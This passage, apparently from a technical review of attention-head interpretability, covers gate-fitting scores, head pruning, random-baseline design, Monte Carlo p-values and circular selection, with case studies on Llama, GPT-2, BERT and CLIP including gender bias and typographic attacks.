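Suppose that "yes" is correct and becomes more probable as the margin grows. Head A adds the same amount to both numbers, so its gate doesn't appear in the formula and training on the task alone never changes it. If that gate starts at 1, it stays at 1 and looks just like the gate of head B, which the answer depends on. The two pushes distinguish these heads because A's gate opens under one push and closes under the other, while B's stays open under both. C's gate stays closed under both because C lowers the margin.

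Nam and colleagues use these patterns to define three roles for heads. Removing a facilitating head should lower performance, removing an interfering head should raise it, and removing an irrelevant head should leave it about the same.

| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | low | low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ |

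Real gates rarely end at exactly 0 or 1. Suppose the fits leave the toy heads with the following values.

| Head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitating | Interfering | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The paper's table defines irrelevance with the formula used here, but its text gives $G^- \times (1 - G^+)$. The table must be right, because a perfectly irrelevant head has $G^+ = 1$ and $G^- = 0$. The table's formula scores that head 1, while the text's formula scores it 0. With the text's formula, head A would score 0.004, the lowest of the three.

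The text's product does measure something, though. Adding up the three scores in the table gives

$$G^- + (1 - G^+) + G^+(1 - G^-) = 1 + G^-(1 - G^+).$$

The extra term is large only in the strange case where a head's gate stays open when pushed to close and closes when pushed to open. For all other heads, the three scores add up to roughly 1.

### Heads' roles in four Llama models

Nam and colleagues fitted gates to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on syntax tasks, commonsense questions and mathematics problems. They repeated every fit with ten random seeds. The table shows the share of heads that scored at least 0.5 for a role.

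| Task | Facilitating | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% |
| Commonsense | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% |

The distribution of scores hardly differed between the four models. Nam and colleagues suggest that mathematics involves more heads because it is more complex and takes several steps. But the targets in the mathematics data are whole written solutions, so a head that only helps to write fluent English or format equations also counts as facilitating. The 52.6 percent of heads counted as facilitating therefore help to produce written solutions, and fewer may help with the mathematics itself.

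Results for individual heads vary a lot between seeds, which these shares don't show. The next table gives the lowest and highest figures among the four models.

| Task | Facilitating in all ten seeds | Facilitating in at least one seed |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Commonsense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

Chance alone would produce some gap between the columns over ten seeds. If every head had an independent 25.6 percent chance of facilitating syntax in each seed, about 95 percent of heads would do so at least once and almost none would do so every time. The real figures are less extreme, so heads differ in how likely they are to facilitate syntax, but only slightly. By contrast, a sizeable group of heads facilitates mathematics in every seed.

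Some heads facilitate a task in one seed and interfere with it in another. In the smallest model, 72.1 percent of heads facilitated syntax in at least one seed and 57.2 percent interfered with it in at least one. Those figures add up to 129.3 percent, so at least 29 percent of the heads did both. In every model and on every task, at most 1.3 percent of heads interfered in all ten seeds.

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads, with little overlap, that can each support the task. In their account, each run settles on one such set, and a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Redundancy among heads would produce this pattern, but a search that stops at different points among many nearly equal settings would also produce it to some extent. To confirm that two seeds led to separate working sets, a researcher could keep only one set at a time and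 measure performance on new problems.

A separate method gives the scores some independent support. In one model, Nam and colleagues looked for important heads by transplanting outputs. For example, they scrambled the worked examples in a prompt, inserted one head's output from the unscrambled version, and checked whether the model recovered the right answer. The heads this method picked out had clearly higher facilitation scores than the rest. For this comparison, they used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits, because a head that looks irrelevant in one fit may facilitate in another.

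### Gates for compression and against memorisation

Two papers from 2026 fit gates for practical purposes. *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* presents SAPER, a method for making DINOv2 image models cheaper to run. Like Li and colleagues' method, SAPER fixes the number of heads to keep, $k$. Head $h$ has a learned score $r_h$ and the gate

$$g_h = F\!\left(\frac{r_h - b}{\tau}\right), \qquad F(u) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^{u} & u \le 0 \\ 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-u} & u > 0. \end{cases}$$

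The method chooses the threshold $b$ so that the gates sum to $k$. As $\tau$ shrinks towards 0, heads above the threshold get gates near 1 and the others get gates near 0. Training then continues with only the top $k$ heads. In nearly all the experiments, the heads' own weights stayed frozen while the rest of the network kept training, either on image labels or to match the original model's internal outputs. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, for a model with 144 heads that starts at 84.1 percent.

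| Heads kept | Trained on labels | Trained to imitate the original |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 58.8% | 73.0% |
| 24 | 74.8% | 80.6% |
| 48 | 79.7% | 82.0% |

With six heads, changing only the training method makes a difference of 14 points. This may be partly because the two methods select different heads, and partly because the rest of the network adapts better with one method than the other.

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) kept the weights frozen and looked for heads they could remove from GPT-2-XL and two Pythia language models without making the models worse at predicting ordinary text. They then measured how removing those heads affected verbatim memorisation. They counted a training text as memorised if the model, given its first $k$ tokens, reproduced the next $k$ exactly.

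Their gates are always fully open or fully closed when the model runs. Gate $h$ is open if $\sigma(\alpha_h)$ is above 0.5, where $\alpha_h$ is a learned number and $\sigma$ is a smooth curve from 0 to 1. For the gradient, the method treats the gate as if it followed the curve, because a hard switch has no useful slope. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{gated}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}} - \log r\big) + \lambda \sum_h \sigma(\alpha_h).$$

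The first term compares the gated model's prediction loss with the original's. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro set $r$ to 1, so this term penalizes any increase in loss but doesn't reward a decrease. The second term pushes gates to close. The researchers fitted the gates on one part of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested them on another. The results for GPT-2-XL with $k = 32$ are below. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

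| Heads switched off | Heads left | Perplexity | Memorised texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| Chosen by the gates | 471 | 9.16 | 473 |
| Random (average of five sets) | 471 | 146.82 | 330 |

Memorisation fell by 44 to 94 percent across the three models, three values of $k$, and two sets of gates. One set was fitted on WikiText and the other on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. Each set roughly preserved performance on the benchmark it was fitted on.

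The random sets reduced memorisation too. In the smaller Pythia model, 2,875 of 20,000 texts survived the WikiText gates and 4,326 survived random removal. Exact recall seems to be fragile when hundreds of heads go missing, whichever heads they are. The gates' main achievement was to find heads whose loss spares ordinary prediction, and it would go too far to call those heads the seat of memorisation. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro themselves conclude that memorisation is spread across the attention heads, since the two benchmarks selected different sets and removing either one suppressed it. (The random counts for GPT-2-XL need some caution, because the same three numbers appear for 729 heads removed and for 558.)

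### What a gate value is evidence of

A gate near 1 is evidence that its head helps, but only if something was pushing the gate to close. Otherwise the gate may have stayed where it started, as head A's did in the first stage. Similarly, in a fit that rewards closing, a gate near 0 may belong to a harmful head or an idle one, and $G^+$ is needed to tell which.

The exact value also depends on how hard the push is. Let the toy model's probability of "yes" be $\sigma(m)$, and fit head B's gate with C switched off. The gate comes to rest where the task's pull equals the push,

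$$3\,g_B(1 - g_B)\big(1 - \sigma(3g_B - 2)\big) = |\lambda|.$$

When $|\lambda|$ is 0.1, a gate that starts open settles at about 0.89. At 0.3 it settles at about 0.70, and at 0.5 the pull is too weak at every setting, so the gate closes almost completely. Head B is equally useful in all three cases. A facilitation score of 0.89 therefore doesn't mean that a head supplies 89 percent of an ability, and a cut-off of 0.5 has no special meaning unless $\lambda$ is specified.

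A score also depends on the data used in the fit. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro call the heads that their gates closed "task-redundant", and those heads were redundant for predicting Wikipedia text. But without them, GPT-2-XL lost more than 90% of its exact recall at $k = 32$. A head with a high irrelevance score may well matter for something the dataset doesn't contain.

Retraining the other weights during pruning tests which heads the model could learn to do without, rather than which it can already do without. Li and colleagues ran their method with and without retraining on BERT, which has 144 heads, using a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. With the weights frozen and 24 heads left, accuracy was somewhat above 70 percent. When they trained the weights alongside the gates, accuracy was still about 80 percent after they had removed more than nine tenths of the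 heads.

Even with frozen weights, fitting the gates can make heads look more necessary than they are, because the search may miss a better set. An earlier method by Michel and colleagues, which ranks heads by how sensitive the loss is to each gate, left BERT with less than 50 percent accuracy at 24 heads. The fitted set scored more than 20 points higher with the same model and number of heads, so the difference comes from which heads were kept. A fitted set that works is good evidence that the model can do that task without the other heads, but failing to find a smaller set that works is weaker evidence that none exists.

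For these reasons, fitted gates are best used to nominate heads, which then need to be checked by plain removal. Nam and colleagues ran one such check on the model with its $G^+$ gates in place. They worked through the heads in order of each score and compared the probability of the target text with those heads' gates set to 1 and to 0. Switching off facilitating heads lowered the probability, switching off irrelevant ones barely changed it, and switching off interfering ones raised it until no interfering heads were left. These results support the three roles, but the $G^+$ gates had already turned down the interfering heads, so a head may matter more or less in that model than in the intact one.

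A stricter check starts from the intact model, with every gate at 1, and sets only the nominated heads to 0. This avoids intermediate gate values, which can change performance just by rescaling a head's contribution. The check also uses examples that played no part in the fitting. A large model has a thousand or more gates, enough to fit quirks of a small dataset, and testing on the same data would not expose this overfitting. Heads that facilitate in every seed are the best candidates for a claim of necessity. If a head facilitates in only one seed out of ten, the model managed in the other nine fits with that head's gate turned down.

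Gates can also be tested on a new task. In a variant of their method, Nam and colleagues fitted gates to preserve performance when a prompt explains a task by instruction, and to destroy it when a prompt explains the task by ten examples. They used six simple word tasks, such as giving a country's capital, and held out each in turn, fitting the gates on the other five. Accuracy with example prompts fell to zero on every held-out task, so the gates had not just picked up the details of the tasks they were fitted on. Accuracy with instructions held up on only three of the six held-out tasks, and on forming plurals it dropped from 98 to 21 percent. When the researchers reversed the two goals, accuracy on plurals fell only from 98 to 92 percent with example prompts, while it fell to zero with instructions. The two formats therefore seem to depend on partly different heads, but how cleanly gates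 can separate them varies with the task.

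## Choosing the heads to compare with

Switching off any heads usually lowers a model's performance, so a ten-point drop means little unless we know how much switching off other heads would lower it. That amount varies a great deal. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, drew 20 random sets of heads from the late layers of each of five CLIP models and stopped those heads from passing on information from the image patches. In the smallest model, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 11.6 points on average, but one set lowered it by 62.1 points and another didn't lower it at all. A ten-point drop after switching off chosen heads in that model would therefore be no reason to think those heads special.

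### Random removal in 2020

Some early results suggested instead that heads are almost interchangeable. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, removed heads at random from BERT and from two translation models with 144 heads each. Removing 75 percent of the heads lowered the BLEU score by 0.87 points for English–Russian translation (from 29.09) and by 0.46 for English–German (from 27.95). Removing half of BERT's heads lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

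Budhraja and colleagues also tested whether earlier claims about important heads were a useful guide. Voita and colleagues had reported that the important heads are mostly in certain layers, so Budhraja and colleagues built pairs of pruned models, one that kept most of the heads in those layers and one that removed most of them. At five levels of pruning, from 25 to 75 percent, the two versions differed by 0.13 to 0.40 BLEU points. The version that kept most of those heads scored higher at three of the five levels.

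However, they trained the models further after pruning, for 30 passes through the data for translation and 10 for BERT, so the results show how well the remaining heads can learn to take over. Without retraining, random removal can do far more damage, as it did in Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's tests on GPT-2-XL. The model and the task also differ, so retraining may not explain the whole difference. A fair baseline for soft pruning has to come from the same model, with the comparison heads switched off in the same way and no further training.

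### Random heads, from anywhere or from the same layers

The simplest comparison set is an equal number of heads drawn at random from the whole model. If pruning the target heads hurts performance clearly more than pruning the random ones, the number of heads lost doesn't fully explain the drop. Many other explanations remain, the most obvious being that the target heads may be in layers where losing any head does more damage. Budhraja and colleagues found an effect of this kind in BERT. Even after retraining, removing middle layers hurt performance more than removing the same number of layers from the top and bottom in 14 of 16 comparisons.

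A layer-matched set controls for location by taking the same number of heads from each layer as the target set. If the target set has two heads in layer 21 and one each in layers 22 and 23, the comparison set does too. Depth in the model then can't explain a larger drop for the targets, but other differences between heads in the same layer might still explain it, such as how much they write to the running state or how useful they are for tasks in general.

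Layer matching is also harder when the target set is large. *Thought Anchors* (2025) tests "receiver heads" in a reasoning model, picking them by kurtosis, a measure of how far a few values stand out from the rest. With 128 target heads, every layer had enough non-target heads for the comparison. With 512, most heads in some late layers were targets, and there the study compared them with the lowest-scoring heads instead of random ones. If 60 percent of a layer's heads are targets, the comparison set needs 60 percent as well, so at least 20 percent of the layer, or a third of the comparison set, must belong to both. This overlap makes any real difference harder to see.

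### Heads with low scores

Comparing the highest-scoring heads with the lowest-scoring ones tests whether the selection score is related to importance. Madasu and colleagues make this type of comparison using CLIP heads with inconsistent descriptions. If pruning each group lowers performance by the same amount, the score is probably useless for identifying important heads. If pruning the high scorers lowers performance more, they may be unusually important, but the low scorers may also contribute unusually little.

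An experiment in *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) illustrates the problem. Bektursun froze one layer of the text model Gemma 4 31B and trained a small network around it to move cubes with a simulated robot arm. Separately, he scored the layer's heads on how strongly they attend to matching words in English sentences. Switching off a high-scoring head cut the success rate from 63.3 to 10.0 percent over 30 attempts. Switching off a low-scoring head from the same layer cut it only to 46.7 percent, so the first drop was 3.2 times as large.

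He then removed each of the layer's 32 heads in turn. The average drop was 25.9 points, so removing the target caused about twice the average drop, not three times. Three other heads caused larger drops than the target, and the low-scoring head ranked 23rd. Across the layer, removing higher-scoring heads tended to cause *smaller* drops, with a rank correlation of 0.37, although the comparison of one high-scoring head with one low-scoring head had suggested the opposite. When Bektursun repeated the training with five random seeds, removing the target still caused a larger drop than removing the low-scoring head, but the average ratio was 1.8.

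The lowest-scoring heads are also a poor comparison when both extremes of a score are informative. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to predict from a code model's attention patterns whether its next token would be right, and scored each head by how it moved the classifier's prediction. A head with a strongly negative score is still relevant, because it signals errors. Removing a few heads from either extreme improved the code model's accuracy, and removing many turned every right answer wrong. Removing heads with scores near zero lowered accuracy gradually, much like removing the same number of random heads. For a score like this, the comparison heads should have scores near zero.

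### Heads with another function

Pruning heads that do a different job tests whether pruning any active, specialised heads would cause the same loss. This comparison is convincing only if the other heads matter for something.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, made such a check in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They selected 100 heads that attend to the part of an image a question refers to and blocked those heads from attending to the image. This is narrower than removing the heads, which could still attend to the text. They measured how much blocking lowered the probability of the right answer when the image showed the object in question, then subtracted the drop when the image showed something unrelated. The selected heads scored about 0.125. The comparison sets included heads that attend mostly to text, heads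 that attend to uninformative tokens, whole layers, and random sets of 200 or 400 heads. None of these scored above 0.025.

When Kadir and Sonntag blocked the comparison heads from attending to text, the probability of the right answer to a question that needs no image fell by 0.23 to 0.78. So a model can depend heavily on a set of heads and still hardly need them for processing an image. This comparison doesn't control for location, because heads with another function are often in other layers. A head may also serve both the task of interest and the supposedly unrelated one.

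### Heads that write as much

Removing a head that adds a large vector to the residual stream may do damage whatever the vector represents. To test whether size explains the damage, a researcher can compare the target heads with heads whose outputs are about as large. Any remaining difference must come from the content of the outputs or the layers the heads are in. If the comparison heads are also matched by layer, it must come from the content.

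Bektursun matched the comparison head in several ways. Pruning his target still lost 2.8 times as many points as pruning a head with a similar average output. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the comparison head had a similarly large block of the output projection, and pruning that head lost about 44 points. Much of the contrast with the low-scoring head could therefore reflect how strongly the target is connected to the running state. But each ratio depends on a single comparison head and 30 attempts. The target still ranked fourth when he adjusted statistically for projection size across all 32 heads.

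Matching heads on output size can overcorrect. Training may have made a head's output large because the model relies on it, and in that case matching on size hides part of the dependence the test is meant to measure. It seems better to report the result with and without size matching than to treat the matched result as the true one.

Other quantities besides output size are worth matching. Kadir and Sonntag also drew random heads with similar amounts of attention to the image, and the effects of their selected heads remained. The match was rough, because their selected sets attended to the image three to six times as much as ordinary layer-matched sets did. A simpler check is more persuasive. The 100 heads with the most attention to the image scored −0.002 on the same measure, so heavy attention to the image cannot be what makes a head necessary for this task.

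### Which heads may enter a random draw

A random comparison requires deciding whether the draws may include target heads. Huang allows this when drawing from all of GPT-2 but not when matching layers. With five targets among 144 heads, the contamination is minor, since about 16 percent of random sets of five contain at least one target. Within layers it can be severe. If three of a layer's 12 heads are targets, 62 percent of random triples from that layer include at least one.

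Excluding the targets from the random draws gives a cleaner contrast but changes what the result means. Suppose that pruning one head causes all the damage and pruning the other 143 causes none. If draws may include targets, about 35 of 1,000 random five-head sets (5 in 144) will contain that head and do as much damage as a target set that contains it. This rate correctly measures how easily someone could have found such a set by luck. If draws exclude targets, no random set comes close, and the target set looks more surprising than it is. Exclusion suits the narrower claim that these heads matter more than the model's other heads.

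The choice of layers to draw comparison heads from matters for similar reasons. Kadir and Sonntag point out that an earlier study of "gaze heads" compared its selection with 100 heads drawn only from layers 20 to 35. This restriction can make sense if the target heads come from the same range, but it only partly matches their depth, because two sets from that range can still differ a lot in how many heads they have near the output.

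### How many draws

Let $B$ be the number of random sets, and let $k$ be the number of them that do at least as much damage as the target set. The Monte Carlo p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

The value $p$ estimates how often a random set would do at least as well as the targets if the targets were no different from randomly chosen heads. The added 1 counts the target set as one of the possible sets, so $p$ cannot be zero. When no random set matches the targets, $p$ takes its smallest possible value, which depends only on the number of draws.

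| Random sets | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/6, about 0.17 |
| 10 | 1/11, about 0.09 |
| 20 | 1/21, about 0.048 |
| 250 | 1/251, about 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,001, about 0.001 |

With five or ten draws, even the best possible result misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Reaching it takes at least 19 draws, and more if a study tests several target sets. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets, and a standard correction multiplies the smallest of 12 p-values by 12. The corrected value would be at least 0.57 with 20 draws, and it can't reach 0.05 with fewer than 239, however strong the effect. They therefore made 250 draws for each of the two most promising sets, which brought the corrected value to 0.048.

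Drawing many random sets of heads need not take much compute. Huang gets 1,000 draws by removing each head once and averaging the single-head effects for each random set, so no further runs of the model are necessary. However, this ignores interactions between heads. If two heads back each other up, removing either one may have no effect while removing both has a large one, which only removing them together will show.

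A p-value also doesn't measure how far the targets stand apart from the random sets. In the test of attention to the image, Kadir and Sonntag's two best sets lay 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average of their random sets, and ten draws would have been enough to show that gap. In their other test, they forced heads to attend to one part of an image and measured how far the model's answer followed. Individual random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, and no selected set did convincingly better than its layer-matched random sets. A single random set would have been almost useless as a baseline there, because it could have made any selection look very good or very bad, depending on the draw.

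### Spread across draws and error across examples

Scores vary between these random sets because the sets contain different heads. The score for any one set is also uncertain, since it would change slightly with a different sample of test questions. These two kinds of uncertainty need separate estimates. Using more test questions reduces only the second.

Kadir and Sonntag's steering test shows why an interval over questions is not enough to judge a selection of heads. One selected set scored 0.148, with a 95 percent interval of 0.114 to 0.183 over 400 questions. The interval is well above zero, so these heads can steer the model's answers. But the set's layer-matched random sets averaged 0.147, so the effect was not due to the selection.

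The interval around the average of the random sets shrinks as the number of draws grows, so a target set can lie outside it even when many individual random sets beat the target. A paper should instead compare the target set with the individual draws and report their standard deviation or, better, their range. The standard deviation alone can mislead when a few draws are disastrous, as in Liu and colleagues' smallest CLIP model.

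Bektursun's experiment has the opposite weakness. He removed every head in the layer, so his comparison doesn't depend on which heads he happened to draw. But he had only 30 attempts per head. A success rate of 46.7 percent means 14 successes, and chance alone could easily change that number by several in either direction.

### Circular selection

The most serious mistake is to choose heads because removing them lowers performance, and then cite the drop on the same examples as evidence that they matter. A measured drop is partly real and partly chance, so choosing the heads with the largest drops also favors heads whose drops were inflated by chance.

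Suppose that none of a model's 144 heads matters for a task, and that the measured drops are pure noise with standard deviation $s$. The five largest drops will still average about $2.2s$. If we compare these five heads with random sets by averaging single-head drops, no set can have a higher average, so $k$ is 0 unless a draw happens to pick the same five. With 1,000 draws, the p-value is then 0.001. The test would give its best possible result for five heads whose average drop on new examples would be about zero.

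Compression researchers do the reverse, selecting heads because removing them does *not* hurt performance. In *Pruning Attention Heads of Transformer Models Using A\* Search*, Parnami, Singh and Joshi (2021) removed heads from BERT step by step, choosing each by its effect on test accuracy, and reported the final accuracy on the same test data. On Amazon reviews, they removed 96 of 144 heads and lost 2.7 points of accuracy. In 100 trials of random removal with a similar allowed loss, removal usually stopped after about 30 heads.

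With 25,000 test reviews, the gap is probably too wide to be due to chance. But the search evaluated possible removals 7,496 times, and accuracy at first rose above that of the intact model. Some of that rise may come from removing heads whose absence happened to suit those particular reviews. The random trials did not use the test data to choose heads.

One remedy is to choose the heads on one part of the examples and measure both the targets and the comparison sets on the rest. Huang does this with two halves of 100 examples each. The split removes the advantage from luck but does not protect against oddities that both halves share, which is a concern when one template generated all the examples.

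The other remedy is to select heads by a criterion that does not use removal. Kadir and Sonntag chose heads by their attention patterns on comic strips and everyday photographs, then tested them on a separate collection of images. Bektursun's scores come from English sentences, a very different domain from robot arms. Such a criterion avoids circularity only if the removal results don't influence any later choice, including how many heads to keep.

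If a researcher tries several criteria or cut-offs, the random comparison should include the same choices. Bektursun did this for a related question, whether four heads that mattered in simple pattern tasks also scored unusually high on English text. With the score and cut-off fixed, the probability of such a match by chance was 0.0013. He then shuffled the scores among the heads 10,000 times, each time keeping the best result from three kinds of score and three cut-offs. The probability rose tenfold to 0.013, which is still small.

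### Gender bias in CLIP

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) used a criterion of this second kind, but their search method partly removed its advantage. They had a CLIP model with 384 heads sort 25,416 photographs of people into 42 professions. The model labelled 78 percent of female doctors and 39 percent of male doctors as nurses. To find heads that contributed to such errors, they compared each head's average output for a profession with text descriptions of the profession and of demographic groups.

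They replaced each chosen head's output with its mean and drew ten random sets of heads, matched by layer, for comparison. Cramér's V measures how strongly the predicted profession depends on gender or age among people with the same actual profession, from 0 (no dependence) to 1 (total dependence).

| Attribute | Heads removed | Accuracy | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | None | 64.30% | 0.381 |
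| Gender | Four chosen | 64.72% | 0.362 |
| Gender | Four random | 64.16% ± 0.27 | 0.381 ± 0.002 |
| Age | None | 64.30% | 0.224 |
| Age | Three chosen | 64.50% | 0.222 |
| Age | Three random | 63.87% ± 0.45 | 0.226 ± 0.001 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across the ten draws, not sampling errors across photographs. For gender, pruning the chosen heads lowered V by 0.019, while pruning random heads left it unchanged on average. That gap is more than nine standard deviations, and no value in a group of ten can lie more than three from the group's average, so none of the random sets can have come close to the same reduction. The p-value is therefore 1/11, or 0.09, the lowest that ten draws allow. Ten more draws would have brought it to 1/21, just under 0.05, if none of them matched the chosen heads. The absolute effect is modest, because most of the bias remains.

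The search for thresholds is a bigger worry. A head counted as biased if it passed two thresholds, one for how clearly it favoured a single demographic group and one for how much it had to do with the profession. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 pairs of thresholds. For each pair they removed all the heads that passed, and they kept the pair that gave the lowest V without reducing accuracy. Because they used the evaluation metric to choose, the lower V and the preserved accuracy in the table were both criteria for selecting the thresholds.

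They acknowledge the risk of circularity and offer three defences. The search picked thresholds, not individual heads; random heads from the same layers showed no comparable effect; and other evidence, such as text descriptions of what the heads encode, agrees with the choice. The first defence helps somewhat, because the thresholds can only produce certain groups of heads. The second is weaker than it sounds, because the chosen set was the best of many tried, while each random set was tried only once.

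By a rough calculation, if all 2,400 pairs had produced independent random sets, with V normally distributed around the random average, the lowest V would be about 3.5 standard deviations below that average. For gender that is 0.374, well above the 0.362 that the chosen heads reached, so the search alone is unlikely to explain the result. For age it is between 0.222 and 0.223, practically the same as the result for the chosen heads. The real search had far fewer independent tries, because neighbouring thresholds mostly select the same heads, but some pairs may also have selected larger sets with more variable effects. Choosing the thresholds on half of the photographs and measuring V on the other half would have settled whether the search explains the results.

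Other results also support the gender finding more than the age finding. Removing a single head in the last layer lowered V among doctors from 0.399 to 0.237, and removing all four gender heads lowered it only a little further, to 0.212. With all four removed, the model recognised 30 percent of female doctors as doctors, up from 13 percent. By contrast, removing the age heads slightly increased the age bias among guards, the profession where it had been worst. Yasser and colleagues conclude that age bias may be spread more widely through the model, or that their method may be bad at finding it.

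The same last-layer head appears in both the age set and the gender set. Removing the three age heads lowered the gender V by 0.015, almost as much as removing the four gender heads. Anyone who had used the age heads as an "unrelated" comparison set would have wrongly concluded that the gender heads were not especially important for gender.

### Typographic attacks

Liu and colleagues looked for heads that make CLIP vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which a word written on an image misleads the model. For example, CLIP classifies a cat as a goose when "Goose" is written across the image. Removing these heads should *improve* performance, but a comparison is still needed. They mainly select heads whose internal features respond to images that have little in common apart from the text in them, a method that uses neither labels nor removal.

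The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on photographs to which an image editor had added a misleading word. The random sets are the 20 per model from the start of this section, each with as many heads as the chosen set.

| CLIP model | Chosen heads | Random, average | Random, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 |
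| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 |

The chosen heads beat every random set in all five models, though only by 0.2 points in the largest. The random sets came from the same late layers but did not match the chosen sets layer by layer, so some of the advantage could come from location. Even so, this is good evidence that the selection was better than chance. Comparing against only one random set can be misleading, since individual sets in the largest model ranged from a loss of 45.6 points to a gain of 12.6.

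Liu and colleagues then applied the approach to larger models that answer questions about images. In Gemma-3 12B, they zeroed the chosen heads in the part that processes the image, and compared them with one random set of the same size from the same layers. Each split of the test has 3,166 questions, and the attacks get harder from the second row down.

| Split | Intact | Chosen heads off | Random heads off |
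|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.76% | 94.63% | 94.31% |
| Easy | 50.69% | 51.67% | 51.83% |
| Medium | 48.61% | 49.65% | 49.62% |
| Hard | 46.65% | 46.90% | 46.02% |

Weakening the chosen heads brought a gain of about a point on the easy and medium splits. Weakening random heads from the same layers brought the same gain, within five questions (last column), so the gain doesn't seem specific to the chosen heads. Perhaps weakening almost any heads in those layers makes the written word slightly less distinct. The chosen heads did better than random ones only on the hard split, by 28 questions.

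For the hard split, Liu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03 against this random set. The test was across questions, so it supports the claim that the chosen heads did better than these particular random heads, but it can't show how they would do against others. With only one random draw, the Monte Carlo p-value can't go below 1/2. Liu and colleagues therefore don't claim that their selection beats random heads in models of this type.

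## A worked case: heads with consistent concepts in CLIP

Madasu and colleagues claim that CLIP depends most on the attention heads that are easiest to describe in words. They scored the heads in the late layers of six CLIP models on how well a single concept fits each head, then switched off the high-scoring heads, the low-scoring heads and random heads. The study, which appeared at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2025, lists the layer and label of every high- and low-scoring head, so readers can check how far the results support the claim.

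### How CLIP classifies a photograph

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, and the two kinds of vector have the same length. Training on captioned pictures teaches the networks to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. If $M_{\text{img}}(I)$ is the vector for image $I$ and $M_{\text{txt}}(t)$ the vector for text $t$, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

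$$\text{sim}(I,t) = \frac{M_{\text{img}}(I) \cdot M_{\text{txt}}(t)}{\lVert M_{\text{img}}(I)\rVert \, \lVert M_{\text{txt}}(t)\rVert}.$$

This allows "zero-shot" classification, which needs no training examples of the classes. A researcher puts each class name into a template, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", and CLIP assigns the photograph to the class whose sentence is most similar to it. The researcher can therefore mask some heads and measure accuracy on a new dataset straight away.

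The image network is a transformer with one extra position, the class token, which gathers information from the whole picture. A matrix $P$ turns the final state at that position into the image vector. The final state is a sum of contributions, so the image vector is one too. Leaving out layer normalisation, head $h$ adds

$$c^h = P\, W_O^h\, r_{\text{cls}}^h,$$

where $r_{\text{cls}}^h$ is the head's result at the class token. Because $c^h$ has the same length as a text vector, one can compare a single head's contribution with a sentence.

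### Five descriptions for each head

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) used this property to describe heads in words. Its algorithm, TextSpan, takes a head's contributions to the representations of many images, along with a large pool of image descriptions written by ChatGPT. It then repeats three steps.

1. For each description, compute the dot product of its vector with the head's contribution to every image.
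2. Pick the description whose dot products vary most from image to image.
3. Remove that description's direction from the head's contributions and from all the other descriptions.

Suppose a head's contributions to four images are $(3,1)$, $(3,-1)$, $(-3,1)$ and $(-3,-1)$, and the pool holds "a dog" at $(1,0)$, "a puppy" at $(0.9, 0.44)$ and "a beach" at $(0,1)$. The variances are 9 for "a dog", about 7.5 for "a puppy" and 1 for "a beach", so TextSpan picks "a dog" first. It then removes that direction, which leaves "a puppy" at $(0, 0.44)$ with a variance of about 0.2. TextSpan therefore picks "a beach" second, although "a puppy" fitted the original contributions far better.

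On a large CLIP model, the algorithm gave one head five descriptions of places, including the Arizona desert and Seoul, and gave another head five letters of the alphabet. Gandelsman and colleagues also used the descriptions to choose heads to remove for a bird-recognition test whose pictures contained a misleading cue. Removing the heads associated with that cue raised accuracy on the worst-affected group of pictures from 48 to 73 percent.

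The paper describes only the heads in the last four layers. Replacing the direct contributions of all earlier attention layers with averages barely changed accuracy on ImageNet. But this replacement affects only the final sum, and the early layers still passed their normal results to the later ones, so the experiment doesn't show that the early heads do nothing.

### From descriptions to a score

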